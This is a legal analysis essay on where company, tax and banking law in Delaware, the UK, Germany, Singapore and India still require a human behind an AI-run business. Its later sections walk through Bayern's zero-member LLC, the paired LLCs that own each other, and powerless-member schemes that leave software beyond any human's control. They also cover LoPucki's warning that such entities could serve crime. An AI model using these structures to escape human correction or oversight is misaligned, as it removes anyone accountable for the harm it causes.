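# Where the Law Requires a Natural Person Behind an AI-Run Business

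## Why does the law ask for a natural person at all?

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. A natural person is a living human being. A legal person is an entity, most often a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Company law, tax law and banking rules still require a human at certain points, for example as a director, as the owner behind the company or as the signatory of a form. A human role is a position that only a natural person may fill. These roles matter especially for an AI-run business, which is one where AI systems make and carry out the ordinary decisions, whoever owns it.

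The word "person" alone rarely settles whether a statute requires a human. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* governs the LLC (limited liability company), a flexible US business form whose owners are called members. It defines "person" to include natural persons, partnerships, trusts, estates, corporations and governments. The definition also covers a nominee, someone who holds a post or shares in their own name on behalf of someone else. Where the Act requires a person, another company will usually do. Legislators who want to require a human generally write "natural person" or "individual".

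### Why an AI system is neither

An AI system is not a human being, and US law does not currently recognise it as a legal person either, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026). They add that the law has not yet settled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and, most recently, Tennessee have ruled out AI personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) still lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that it became law on April 28, 2026. The law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee Code. Alexander and Caviola expect these statutes to have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The statutes mainly stop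 judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

Stephen Thaler filed two UK patent applications in 2018 and maintained that the inventor was DABUS, a machine he owned. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. It also rejected his fallback argument that owning the machine gave him a right to patent whatever it devised. The ruling interprets one patent statute and does not affect company law, but it shows that an application can fail if it names a machine where the law requires a human. The patent office treated both of Thaler's applications as withdrawn.

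None of this prevents an AI system from doing a company's work, because the company is the legal person and the software is a tool it uses. Alexander and Caviola point out that the state bans leave open whether non-persons may run a corporation, so someone might already be able to set one up with AI agents in charge. An owner who wants an AI-run business therefore needs to fill the human roles but doesn't need to win personhood for the software.

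### One company from formation to lawsuit

Suppose one owner sets up a Delaware LLC to sell printed maps online, and software sets the prices, orders the stock and answers the customers. Delaware is the natural place to look because it dominates US company law. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that 68% of the Fortune 500 had their legal home there in 2022.

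Forming a company in Delaware takes a single document, a certificate of formation, which one or more "authorized persons" sign and file with the Secretary of State. The certificate gives the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, the person or firm that receives legal papers on its behalf. It need not name an owner or a manager. Under the Delaware Code, the signature may be electronic, and someone who signs as an agent need not show the state proof of authority. But the signature counts as an oath, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in the certificate are true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief.

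Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an AI system probably could not complete this step alone because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. The text of the Act only partly supports her view. The authorized signer must be a person, which excludes software but includes corporations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* is just as open for ordinary corporations, since it lets one corporation found another. Some human presumably acted for the founding company at some point, though perhaps years earlier and for an unrelated purpose.

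The registered agent may be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself. The Delaware Division of Corporations requires the agent to have a physical street address in Delaware and to be generally present there during business hours. The Act expressly allows one agent to serve many companies. It also requires the map seller to give its agent a communications contact, someone at the company whom the agent can reach.

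The requirement becomes strict when a company applies for a tax number. According to *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, an article by the law firm Nossaman, a new US company needs an employer identification number before it can open a bank account or start a payroll. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues the number only if the applicant names a responsible party, someone who owns or controls the business and directly or indirectly manages its funds. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* says this party must be a person, not an entity, with an exception only for government bodies. The applicant gives the person's name and taxpayer number, and the company must report any change within 60 days. An individual with authority to bind the company must also sign the form, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*.

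The map seller's bank must then make its own identity checks. These include identifying a control person, meaning a natural person with significant responsibility for managing the company. The bank must do this even when nobody owns a large share of the company.

The firm can now trade, and its contracts bind the company itself. Many, such as a customer's order on the website, involve no handwritten signature. A landlord or lender is more likely to insist on a named individual who can show authority to commit the company.

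Yearly duties depend on the state and the type of company. A Delaware corporation files an annual report that names its directors, but a Delaware LLC pays a flat tax and files no such report. Someone still has to pay attention to the LLC, because it loses its certificate of formation if its registered agent resigns and it fails to appoint another within 30 days. A manager who discovers a false statement in the certificate must promptly correct it, and if there is no manager, any member who discovers it must do so.

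Finally, a customer sues. The section on service of process in the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* (2023) lets the customer have the papers delivered in person to a manager in Delaware or to the registered agent. The papers can also be left at the manager's "dwelling house", a term that makes sense only if the manager has a home. If the agent has resigned and nobody has replaced it, the customer can serve the Secretary of State instead, so a lawsuit can begin without any human at the company knowing of it. But if the other side demands sworn testimony from the company, a human has to give it.

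### What the human is for

Requiring a natural person can provide someone to hold liable, someone to reach and summon, someone whose consent makes a signature legally binding, and someone through whom investigators can trace money.

Most arguments about AI and company law start with liability. A court can fine a company or seize what it owns, but cannot put it in prison. Alexander and Caviola observe that deterring a corporation ultimately depends on the individuals inside it, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. They also consider whether a court might influence an AI agent directly by taking away its money and computing power, which an agent with goals of its own would need. On this view, refusing personhood could make accountability harder, because an autonomous agent might cause harm for which no human or company was clearly at fault. Legislators tend to fear that granting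 personhood would make accountability harder. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Alexander and Caviola concede that the effect of personhood on AI behaviour remains unclear. Until somebody shows that threatening an AI system's assets changes its conduct, the case for keeping a human who can be punished seems stronger.

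A registered agent exists so that people can reach a business at a known address during office hours. Similarly, Nossaman attributes the IRS's responsible-party rule partly to a wish to reduce "zombie entities" with no live person the agency can contact.

Consent is harder to define. A signature means that somebody knew the contents of a document and agreed to answer for them. A program cannot supply that, even if its electronic signature looks like any other. The oath in Delaware's certificate of formation depends on the signer's knowledge and belief, and a perjury charge requires a defendant.

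The IRS refuses nominees because tracing money requires identifying the human who actually controls it. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the agency objects that nominees keep it from learning who owns an entity, and it has found that they make tax non-compliance easier.

The table sets out which of these purposes each stage mainly serves for the map seller.

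| Stage | Who must appear | Must it be a human? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Authorized person who signs the certificate | No, a company counts as a person | Consent, liability |
| Legal address | Registered agent | No, a firm may serve | Reach |
| Tax number | Responsible party | Yes | Tracing money, reach |
| Bank account | Control person | Yes | Tracing money |
| Contracts | Someone with authority to commit the company | Depends on the contract and the other side | Consent |
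| Yearly upkeep | Whoever pays, files and corrects the record | Depends on state and company type | Reach, liability |
| Lawsuit | Manager or agent to receive papers; witness to testify | Only for testimony | Reach, liability |

A person who serves one of the law's purposes may be useless for another. A professional registered agent is easy to find and will reliably forward a summons, but doesn't know where the map seller's profits go. A nominee can sign, and can perhaps be sued, while the person who controls the money stays hidden.

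### Three questions for every rule

It follows that the presence of a human role in a statute tells us rather little until we know how the role works. Three questions bring this out:

- Must a human fill the role?
- May the same human fill it for many companies?
- Does anyone check that the human is real and willing?

The wording of the law, such as the choice between "person" and "individual", usually determines whether a human must fill the role. In Thaler's case, however, the judges had to work it out from the structure of the Patents Act.

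It matters whether one human may serve many companies, because companies cost little to create. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a related argument about capital in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He argues that if AI systems became legal persons, owners could create such entities at almost no cost and split their activity among many of them, so a capital requirement set per entity would lose its force. The same reasoning arguably applies to a rule that requires one human per company, which restrains very little if the same human can serve a thousand companies.

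Checking the human means confirming both that the person exists and that they know the company is using their name, since a real person may not know. Many offices just record what applicants tell them. The patent office, for example, knew that DABUS was a machine because the applicant, Thaler, said so.

The IRS strictly requires a business's responsible party to be a natural person, and doesn't accept a company, trust or partnership. But its published guidance doesn't limit how many companies one person can be the responsible party for. The guidance asks for a name and a taxpayer number as proof of the person, and doesn't describe any meeting, face check or message asking whether the person agreed. A valid number suggests that its holder exists, but doesn't establish that the holder has ever heard of the map seller. The ban on nominees is legally binding, but on the face of the guidance,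 it relies on applicants telling the truth.

### Why the matter arises now

For most of the history of company law, these distinctions made little practical difference because a working business already had people who could fill the human roles with little extra effort. The director ran the firm, the bookkeeper signed the tax forms, and somebody was in the office to receive a summons.

Software can now take over more of that work. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, Junhai Liu of Renmin University writes that China's national "AI+" initiative and local policies supporting one-person companies are speeding the spread of "one person + AI" businesses there (*Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies*, 2026). Liu notes that officials use the term "one-person company" loosely, sometimes applying it to sole proprietors too.

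Delaware is considering a more radical proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. An article in Fortune (2026) describes and argues for the idea, but it is not evidence that an AI agent can run a firm competently. Fasken reports that an AIC would need no directors, executives or employees, that critics call it a "solution in search of a problem", and that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. Yet the bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would still require each applicant for the trial programme to name an individual as its point of contact with the state.

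If software takes over pricing, purchasing and correspondence, the only people a firm still needs may be those the law requires. The map seller would then keep a human, perhaps only for the tax form, the bank and testimony in court.

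## Must a company have a human director?

The map seller doesn't need a human director because it is an LLC. If its owner had set up a Delaware corporation instead, the company would have needed a board of directors, the body that runs a corporation or supervises those who do. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's corporation chapter requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", so software could not have served on it.

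Delaware law requires little else of the director. A company needs only one, who need not own shares or live in Delaware, may join meetings by telephone, and may skip meetings by consenting electronically to each decision. The same person may hold every other office in the company unless the company's own rules forbid it. A director may also consent in advance to a decision that takes effect later, but only up to 60 days ahead, and the consent fails if the director has resigned or withdrawn it by then. An owner therefore can't collect signed consents and let software use them for years.

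A close corporation, a type of Delaware corporation with few shareholders, can also operate without a board. Its founding certificate may provide that the shareholders manage it themselves, and under section 351 of the Delaware Code (2020 text) they then carry all the liabilities of directors. Rhee (2024) points out in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the shareholders may be companies, so a close corporation can do without a human director.

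Scholars disagree about whether an ordinary corporation can do the same. Section 141(a) has the board manage the corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate. Rhee reports that Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks this makes the board optional, while Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson think the law does not let companies manage a corporation. Rhee sides with Bainbridge and Henderson, because otherwise a single clause in the certificate would defeat the natural-person rule. Delaware's courts have not directly decided the question. Even on LoPucki's reading, the certificate would have to give the board's powers to a "person or persons", which might include another company but not software.

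LLC law is much clearer. The Delaware LLC Act defines "person" broadly enough that another company may manage an LLC, and Rhee describes this as an everyday arrangement. He suspects that the law treats the two forms differently because LLCs and partnerships are mostly small and based on contracts, while corporations have always been large enough for the public to want a human who is accountable for them.

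### How other countries fill the post

In the UK, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two. At least one director must be a natural person, and every human director must be 16 or over. According to the Act's official explanatory note, any legal person can be a director, so companies may take the remaining seats. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a director.

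A company can continue for a time without a human director, but the Secretary of State may order it to appoint one within one to three months. If it ignores the order, the company and its officers commit an offence punishable by a fine. Before the 2006 Act, the UK had no restriction on companies serving as directors, according to a University of Oxford (2017) law blog post.

Parliament voted in 2015 to go further and require every director to be a natural person, with exceptions that ministers would set by regulation. More than ten years later, the general ban is still not in force. The new sections appear in the Act, but since March 2024 they have applied only "for specified purposes", presumably so that ministers can prepare the exceptions. Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*, an undated law firm article, confirms that the restriction is not yet in force. Companies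 House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the UK company registrar's transition plan, updated in August 2026, describes the restriction but gives no date for it.

Once the limits apply, only a UK company whose own directors are all human, with verified identities, will be able to serve as a director. Existing corporate directors that don't qualify will lose their posts a year later. This would shorten the chains of companies that can stand behind a board, but the minimum number of humans would still be one.

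Germany has no such second tier. Its standard private company, the GmbH, needs at least one managing director, and section 6 of the GmbH Act reserves the post for natural persons with full legal capacity. The Act doesn't require the managing director to live in Germany. Section 145 of Singapore's Companies Act 1967 requires every director to be a natural person aged 18 or over, and at least one to ordinarily live in Singapore. A foreign owner must therefore find a local director, even if the whole business runs on servers elsewhere.

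India's Companies Act 2013 also limits each person to 20 directorships at once, of which no more than 10 may be in public companies.

| Company | Humans required | May a company fill the post? | Residence rule | Limit on posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | 1 director, except in some close corporations | No | None | None |
| Delaware LLC | None | Yes | None | None |
| UK private company | 1 director | Yes, alongside a human | None | None |
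| UK public company | 1 of at least 2 directors | Yes, alongside a human | None | None |
| German GmbH | 1 managing director | No | None | None |
| Singapore company | 1 director | No | At least one director ordinarily resident | None |
| Indian private company | 2 directors | No | At least one director in India for 182 days of the year | 20 companies, at most 10 of them public |

For someone who plans many AI-run businesses, the last column matters most. One person can be the director of a thousand Delaware corporations, but a thousand Indian private companies need at least 100 people, because each company must have two directors and one person can hold at most 20 directorships. (India also allows a one-person company with a single director, which would halve the number.) Enforcing a cap requires a register that shows which appointments belong to the same person. The UK now gives each director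 who verifies their identity a personal code that links all of their appointments, so it could count them, but it doesn't limit them.

### What a director has to do, and risks

A Delaware director owes the company duties of care and loyalty. According to Rhee, the duty of care mainly requires directors to make informed decisions, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to advance their own interests at the company's expense.

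Courts rarely second-guess the decision itself. Under the business judgment rule, directors escape personal liability if they acted in good faith, with reasonable care and in the company's best interests. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) explains that US and German law protect directors explicitly, while in the UK and France the protection comes from procedural and evidential hurdles for claimants. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case that Rhee quotes, the judge wrote that even a "stupid" decision does not make directors liable if the board used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. A director who questions the software's forecast before making a bad decision is therefore safer from liability than one who never reads it.

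Other duties are clerical but carry criminal penalties. UK directors are personally responsible for filing the company's annual accounts and its confirmation statement, a yearly check of its registered details. Companies House (2026) reports that courts convicted 360 directors from 332 companies of filing offences between January and March 2026. The fines for missing accounts came to £129,970 over 355 convictions, or about £366 each. Disqualification is a heavier penalty that bars someone from being a director. Courts disqualified 23 directors in the first half of 2026, for between six months and five years.

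A director can also be at fault for someone else's omission. Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) describes a director who had verified his own identity but had to pay £515 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that his co-director verified his. More serious failures can lead to prison. In Germany, for example, a managing director who deliberately fails to file for insolvency when the law requires it faces up to three years.

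The director is still the defendant if an AI system misses a filing date, even though the system may well be better than a busy human at remembering such dates.

### Adviser, delegate or director

Current law treats an AI system very differently depending on whether it advises the directors, carries out work they delegate, or serves as a director itself.

The law poses little difficulty when AI only advises human directors. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their own decisions with the company's AI predictions and to rely on its output for difficult judgment calls. Kelley, in the *UC Law Science and Technology Journal*, finds that current statutes limit AI to non-voting roles, and proposes hybrid boards in which AI supports human directors.

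An adviser's legal status affects how far a director can rely on its advice. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, and on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The expert must be a "person", and an AI system isn't one. If an employee reviews the software's analysis and presents it to the board, the director can arguably rely on the employee. An AI-run business with no employees would have the most use for this protection, but its director reads the software's report directly, so the protection is much less certain unless the report counts as a company record.

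Delegation goes further, since the AI system acts without asking first. Delaware allows this in principle, because a corporation's affairs may be managed "under the direction of" the board. Langenbucher notes that the law encourages directors to delegate many decisions to officers and employees. If the map seller were a corporation, its director wouldn't have to approve each price or stock order.

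The director would still have to supervise. Under *Caremark*, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports problems to them, and must not ignore its warnings. The map seller's director would need to hear about unpaid taxes or repeated complaints about undelivered maps, and have some means of stopping the software.

A board can also give away too much of its authority. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), a case about an agreement among shareholders, a Delaware court asked whether the agreement removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. In 2024, Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule for agreements with shareholders, but a software supplier is not normally a shareholder. A contract that forbade the board to override the supplier's software would probably fail the test.

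None of the statutes in the table allows an AI system to be a director, with its own vote and duties. A board could promise always to vote as the software recommends, but its human members would remain the directors and would be liable for failing to use their own judgment. UK law also recognises a shadow director, a person whose instructions the board habitually follows, and in some cases punishes that person as an officer of the company. Because software is not a person, the label would more naturally apply to whoever controls it.

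Poland's Commercial Companies Code allows only natural persons to sit on a company's management board. Rhee cites a Polish company with an AI robot as its chief executive as a sign that other countries don't require a human, but the robot's title does not make it a member of the board.

### The argument for dropping the requirement

Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, a note in the UC Law Journal, proposes that US corporations should be allowed, but not required, to appoint AI directors alongside humans and organisations. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can help in ways humans can't, that the usual justifications for the natural-person rule fail, and that freedom to design a board suits American ideals of business and contract. Daeenabi also argues that the law would be simple to change. That seems right as a matter of drafting, at least for Delaware, where the rule is one clause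 in section 141(b).

Bainbridge and Henderson had already proposed letting companies serve as boards. In the University of Oxford post, one of the two argues that specialist "board service providers" would have many advantages over individual directors. Such a provider would at least be a legal person with assets a court could reach. It could also use AI for most of its work, giving its clients AI-run boards in practice without anyone having to recognise AI as a director.

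Rhee makes the fullest economic case for AI managers. A human manager costs a firm a salary plus whatever the firm loses when the manager puts personal gain first. An AI manager would have no use for wealth, so both costs would fall and the savings would go to the owners. Rhee also thinks an AI would be a better fiduciary (someone legally required to act for another's benefit), because the rules of loyalty are fairly simple and an AI would lack the greed, apathy and hidden motives that lead humans to break them.

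Rhee makes some large assumptions. He is writing about a future AI with self-awareness and agency, whose makers have trained it properly and given it the right priorities. If that training failed, the AI manager could have hidden aims without being greedy. Rhee also assumes that the AI's seller won't charge so much that the savings disappear.

But I think the more basic problem is the comparison.

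An owner who uses AI as a tool already saves most of a human manager's salary and pays only for a director to supervise the AI. Dropping the requirement for a human director would save only that director's pay, which is much less than replacing a whole management team would save.

Large companies are supposed to have independent directors who can stand up to management. In *The Independence Illusion*, Resnick (2026) argues that boards were never built for neutrality and that AI directors would expose this. ECGI's *AI Directors and the Independence Illusion* makes the same case and adds that engineers can patch an algorithm but not a friendship. On this view, the natural-person rule protects a social elite. The criticism may be fair to some boards, but an AI director also depends on whoever trains, configures and pays for it. Independence also matters little in a company like the map seller,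 which has a single owner and so no outside shareholders to protect.

### The case for someone to punish

Rhee would keep humans on corporate boards. He calls AI a "moral blackbox" and thinks corporations affect too many people to justify the risk. After a scandal such as Enron's accounting fraud, the public wants to know which individuals were responsible, and would not accept a series of shell companies as the answer. Rhee would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, such as LLCs. This compromise fits existing law, but an LLC can grow as large and consequential as a corporation.

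Courts already look for the human behind a company that serves as manager. In *USACafes* (1991), a corporation was the formal manager of a limited partnership, and investors alleged that the corporation's directors had taken side payments to sell the partnership's assets too cheaply. The Delaware court let the investors sue those directors personally. Courts later extended the principle to LLCs. Rhee argues that this search always ends at a natural person today, but would not if the manager were a truly autonomous AI.

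Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* finds the same pattern in India, where even a Hindu deity can be a legal person. The deity acts through a human manager, called a shebait, just as a company acts through its directors. The article concludes that legal persons have always acted through an identifiable human who bears responsibility for the decisions, so legal personhood gives no support to AI directors.

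A responsible human is useful for these reasons, but putting a human name on a register may not provide one. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) lists "front directors" among the common abuses of the UK register. Someone who lends their name for a fee may know nothing about the business, and an average fine of £366 is unlikely to worry them if the fee is good. Disqualification would end their income from such posts, but the owner could then pay someone else. The threat of punishment makes an AI-run business safer only if the director has something to lose and can find out what the software is doing and stop it. The statutes in the table that require a human set no test of whether that person understands the system.

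The abstract of Rhee's later paper, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nobody and nothing should run a firm unless duty and accountability can apply to them. Delaware's LLC law already falls short of that standard for human managers. As Rhee notes in the earlier article, an LLC's operating agreement may eliminate fiduciary duties completely. The members can still enforce the agreement and a basic obligation of good faith that Delaware doesn't let them waive. But the map seller could lawfully have another company as its manager, and neither that company nor the people behind it would have to owe the map seller a duty of care or loyalty.

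## Can a company exist with no human owners?

A map seller whose manager is another company still has an owner. An LLC's owners are its members, and the Delaware Code lets a company be a member, so the map seller could belong to a second LLC, which could belong to a third. Such a chain normally ends with a human being. Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a company with no owner at the end of the chain. He calls it a zero-member LLC, and he thinks US law already permits it.

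### How the last owner leaves

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps. For the map seller they would be:

1. The founder files the certificate of formation and becomes the only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC takes whatever actions the software determines, within any terms the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers the computers to the LLC, along with any intellectual property that would restrict the software.
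4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC owns the maps and makes the contracts, and its operating agreement makes the software's output count as the LLC's decision. The software itself does not become a person. It can be simple, but a court must be able to verify its output. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud storage and an automated escrow agent. The company would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

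Forming a one-owner LLC and giving it property are both routine today, though one-owner companies once looked like a loophole. Binding the company to a program is a little less certain. Bayern considers a possible objection, drawn from the work of Lauren Scholz, another law professor, that an agreement may be too vague to enforce if it defers to software in an open-ended way. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can add as much detail as necessary. He also points out, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, that some business owners already receive payments under formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. That is a narrower use of software than letting it make every decision, but the principle seems the same.

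Most of the dispute concerns the founder's withdrawal.

### Ninety days without a member

Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on it. Section 701 dissolves an LLC that has gone "90 consecutive days" without a member.

On its own, that rule gives the map seller three months. But LLC statutes are mostly default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement doesn't provide otherwise. The uniform act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and according to Bayern the 90-day limit is not on the list. The official comment to section 701 also describes the section's provisions as default rules, except for those on dissolution by a court or the state. A founder could therefore lengthen the period or remove it. This is a strong argument based on the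 statute's wording.

The argument is much weaker under the Delaware Code, which defines a domestic LLC as one "having 1 or more members". Dissolution is triggered by the absence of members itself, not by the end of a grace period, unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period that the LLC's agreement sets. The new member can be the last member's personal representative, such as an executor, or someone admitted under a clause written for the purpose. The new membership takes effect from the moment the last member left, so legally the company was never without a member.

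A founder could write a very long period into a Delaware agreement, since the section sets no maximum. The company would then have longer to find a member, but it would still have to find one. New York's statute, which Bayern also cites, similarly provides that an LLC with no members dissolves, but allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's reading questionable for both New York and the uniform act. He cites blog posts in which the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that a memberless LLC can exist only briefly under either.

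Even if the map seller dissolved, it would continue to exist while it wound up its affairs. During that period, a company sells its property, pays its debts and can still sue. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York ruling that treated dissolution as the "utter extinction" of a corporation, but Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that ruling the next year. He adds that winding up can take years and that software could in principle direct it.

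Delaware's rules for winding up a company are written for companies that have people to do it. The winding-up section of the Delaware Code gives the job to a manager or, if there is none, to the members or someone they approve. Whatever remains after the debts are paid goes to the members, and the section names no one else to take it if the company has no members. This is fairly good evidence that Delaware's legislators had in mind a business whose sole owner had died or left, not one intended to carry on without an owner.

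### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has another method that avoids leaving an LLC without members. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software. A then becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, so the 90-day period never begins.

This would appear to satisfy Delaware's definition too, because the members of an LLC may be other LLCs. Corporations face an obstacle because Delaware doesn't let a corporation vote its own shares, even through another corporation in which it holds a majority. Directors could otherwise use such votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no equivalent rule in the typical LLC statute. He notes that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, because the agreements already settle who decides.

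LoPucki accepts this construction, which he calls a "dyad", though he has doubts about the memberless version. His agreement carries some weight because he considers the result dangerous and would presumably prefer it to be impossible. Still, a judge could consider both companies together and ask whether entities owned only by each other have the members that the statute requires. Bayern answers that LLC law leaves such arrangements to the parties. That is a reasonable inference from the statutes, but none of them states it as a rule.

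### Owners without power

A third approach keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to intervene. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or any change to the agreement. Eleven refusals would block a proposal, and the founder pays 20 members to promise always to vote no. Requiring unanimous consent from four like-minded members would be simpler and have much the same effect.

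Bayern defends the zero-member LLC by comparing it to an LLC with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. In the shorter article, he asks whether there is really a difference between the two. Nobody doubts that an LLC may have thousands of members or that its agreement may require unanimity. If the members can never agree, the software runs the company just as it would if there were no members.

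The comparison works for control, but less well for the other purposes that a natural person serves in company law. Even a powerless member has a name and an address, and can be questioned by investigators. A member can also go to court. In Delaware, a judge can dissolve an LLC that can no longer reasonably carry on business under its agreement, but the application has to be made by or for a member or manager. Bayern acknowledges this risk to his 1,000-member company but notes that courts rarely grant such requests. A memberless company avoids the risk because nobody is left who is entitled to apply.

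Bayern also points out that a single cooperating owner can already let software make every decision, which I find the more important point for an AI-run business. No one disputes that a single-member LLC is legal, but its owner can change the agreement at any time and take the money. The map seller's founder therefore has no reason to withdraw unless they want to ensure that no human, including themselves, can take the business back.

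### Would a court accept it?

Scherer developed his objections in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. As Bayern reports them, he argues that an LLC stops being an LLC when it has no members, because New York defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also argues that the statutes place management in the hands of members or managers, which implies that some exist. More broadly, he claims that the result would be absurd and that courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended.

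Bayern replies that a definition shouldn't override the specific rules on dissolution. New York's definition, like Delaware's, applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of New York's statute expressly covers LLCs that have lost their last member. Virginia allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The drafters of the uniform act also chose to allow "shelf" LLCs, which someone registers in advance and holds until a buyer needs one.

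These examples show that a memberless LLC is legally possible, but not that legislators meant to allow a permanent one that trades. A shelf company is meant to lack an owner only temporarily, and Bayern concedes that it differs from an entity operating autonomously. Two years earlier, Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) conceded more in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, writing that state LLC statutes "often do not permit or envision" this type of entity, before describing how to create one anyway.

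Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by asking what a court would do. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who runs the LLC. It is hard to say what legal wrong they have suffered. If the court dissolved the LLC, should the seller get the house back and keep the money too? Bayern thinks judges would see no injustice to correct. He also thinks a busy online company might have completed millions of transactions before anyone complained.

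The example is persuasive about past sales, but a court could treat the LLC as dissolved without undoing them. It could leave the company's contracts in place and have someone sell the house and pay the creditors. The first challenge may also come from a party with a better claim than an offended neighbour, such as a tax authority or an unpaid supplier who wants to know who is winding up the company.

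Bayern's 2019 essay cites no ruling for or against this kind of LLC. He reasons by analogy from decisions about deadlocked owners, dissolution, and which state's law governs a company, and he expects some questions to stay open until people use these structures. Forming the company and transferring property to it rest on settled law, and I think a court would probably enforce an agreement that follows software. The pair of LLCs has a better chance of being upheld than the memberless LLC, which depends on a court agreeing that a founder may delete the deadline for finding a new member.

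### The argument that it is dangerous

LoPucki worries that Bayern may be right about the law. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a company in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation, and the company's human creator can no longer modify the algorithm. Such a company could own property, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

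LoPucki expects these entities to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-controlled businesses because they could not be arrested and would not fear punishment. A founder might want one to fund terrorism, harass opponents or manipulate share prices. LoPucki also mentions philanthropy, because an algorithm might follow a donor's instructions more faithfully than a charity does. He thinks a harmful algorithm would be more dangerous if it had a company, which would give it an identity to trade under and hide the fact that no human controls it.

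The concern about punishment is well founded, but criminals can already hide behind ordinary companies, and LoPucki's own evidence about anonymity is about those. He reports that in 2018 most US states registered companies without asking who owned them. A person who uses such a company with software that follows instructions gets most of the concealment a zero-member LLC would provide, and can still spend the profits. The zero-member LLC adds something mainly when the founder doesn't want the profits or the software has aims of its own.

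Bayern thinks the law should deal with abuse directly. He notes that people have used conventional LLCs to conceal who owns expensive property, and nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd. A zero-member LLC would also remain subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. But a fine or a lawsuit reaches only the company's assets, and the four steps don't require the founder to leave enough money in the company to pay for the harm it causes.

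Daniel Gervais and John Nay took a more hopeful view in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an October 2023 essay in *Science*. They wrote that entities which no human directs may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, hence "interspecific". They advised lawmakers against trying to ban powerful AI, and argued that putting AI systems inside a legal form could reduce bad behaviour because courts would have a defendant. They also called for research on building legal rules into AI agents and on training other AI systems to check compliance.

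A legal form would help people harmed by an AI system that would otherwise have no company or owner, because it would give them a defendant. It would leave people harmed by the map seller worse off, because the founder was already there to sue or question and has now left.

### Why one state may be enough

Bayern's argument can work even if some states reject it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts decide questions about a company's organisation, such as who its members are, by the law of the state that formed it. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, cites *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court described the doctrine as the principle that only one state should regulate a corporation's internal affairs. A founder could therefore form a company in the state with the most permissive law and trade in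 the others.

An LLC that does business outside its home state ordinarily has to register in the other state as a foreign company, but registering doesn't change its membership. Delaware, for example, requires at least one member for LLCs formed in Delaware. For an LLC formed elsewhere, the Delaware Code leaves the meaning of "member" to the law of the LLC's home state and sets no minimum number. A zero-member LLC from another state might therefore be able to register in Delaware, even though it couldn't survive under Delaware law.

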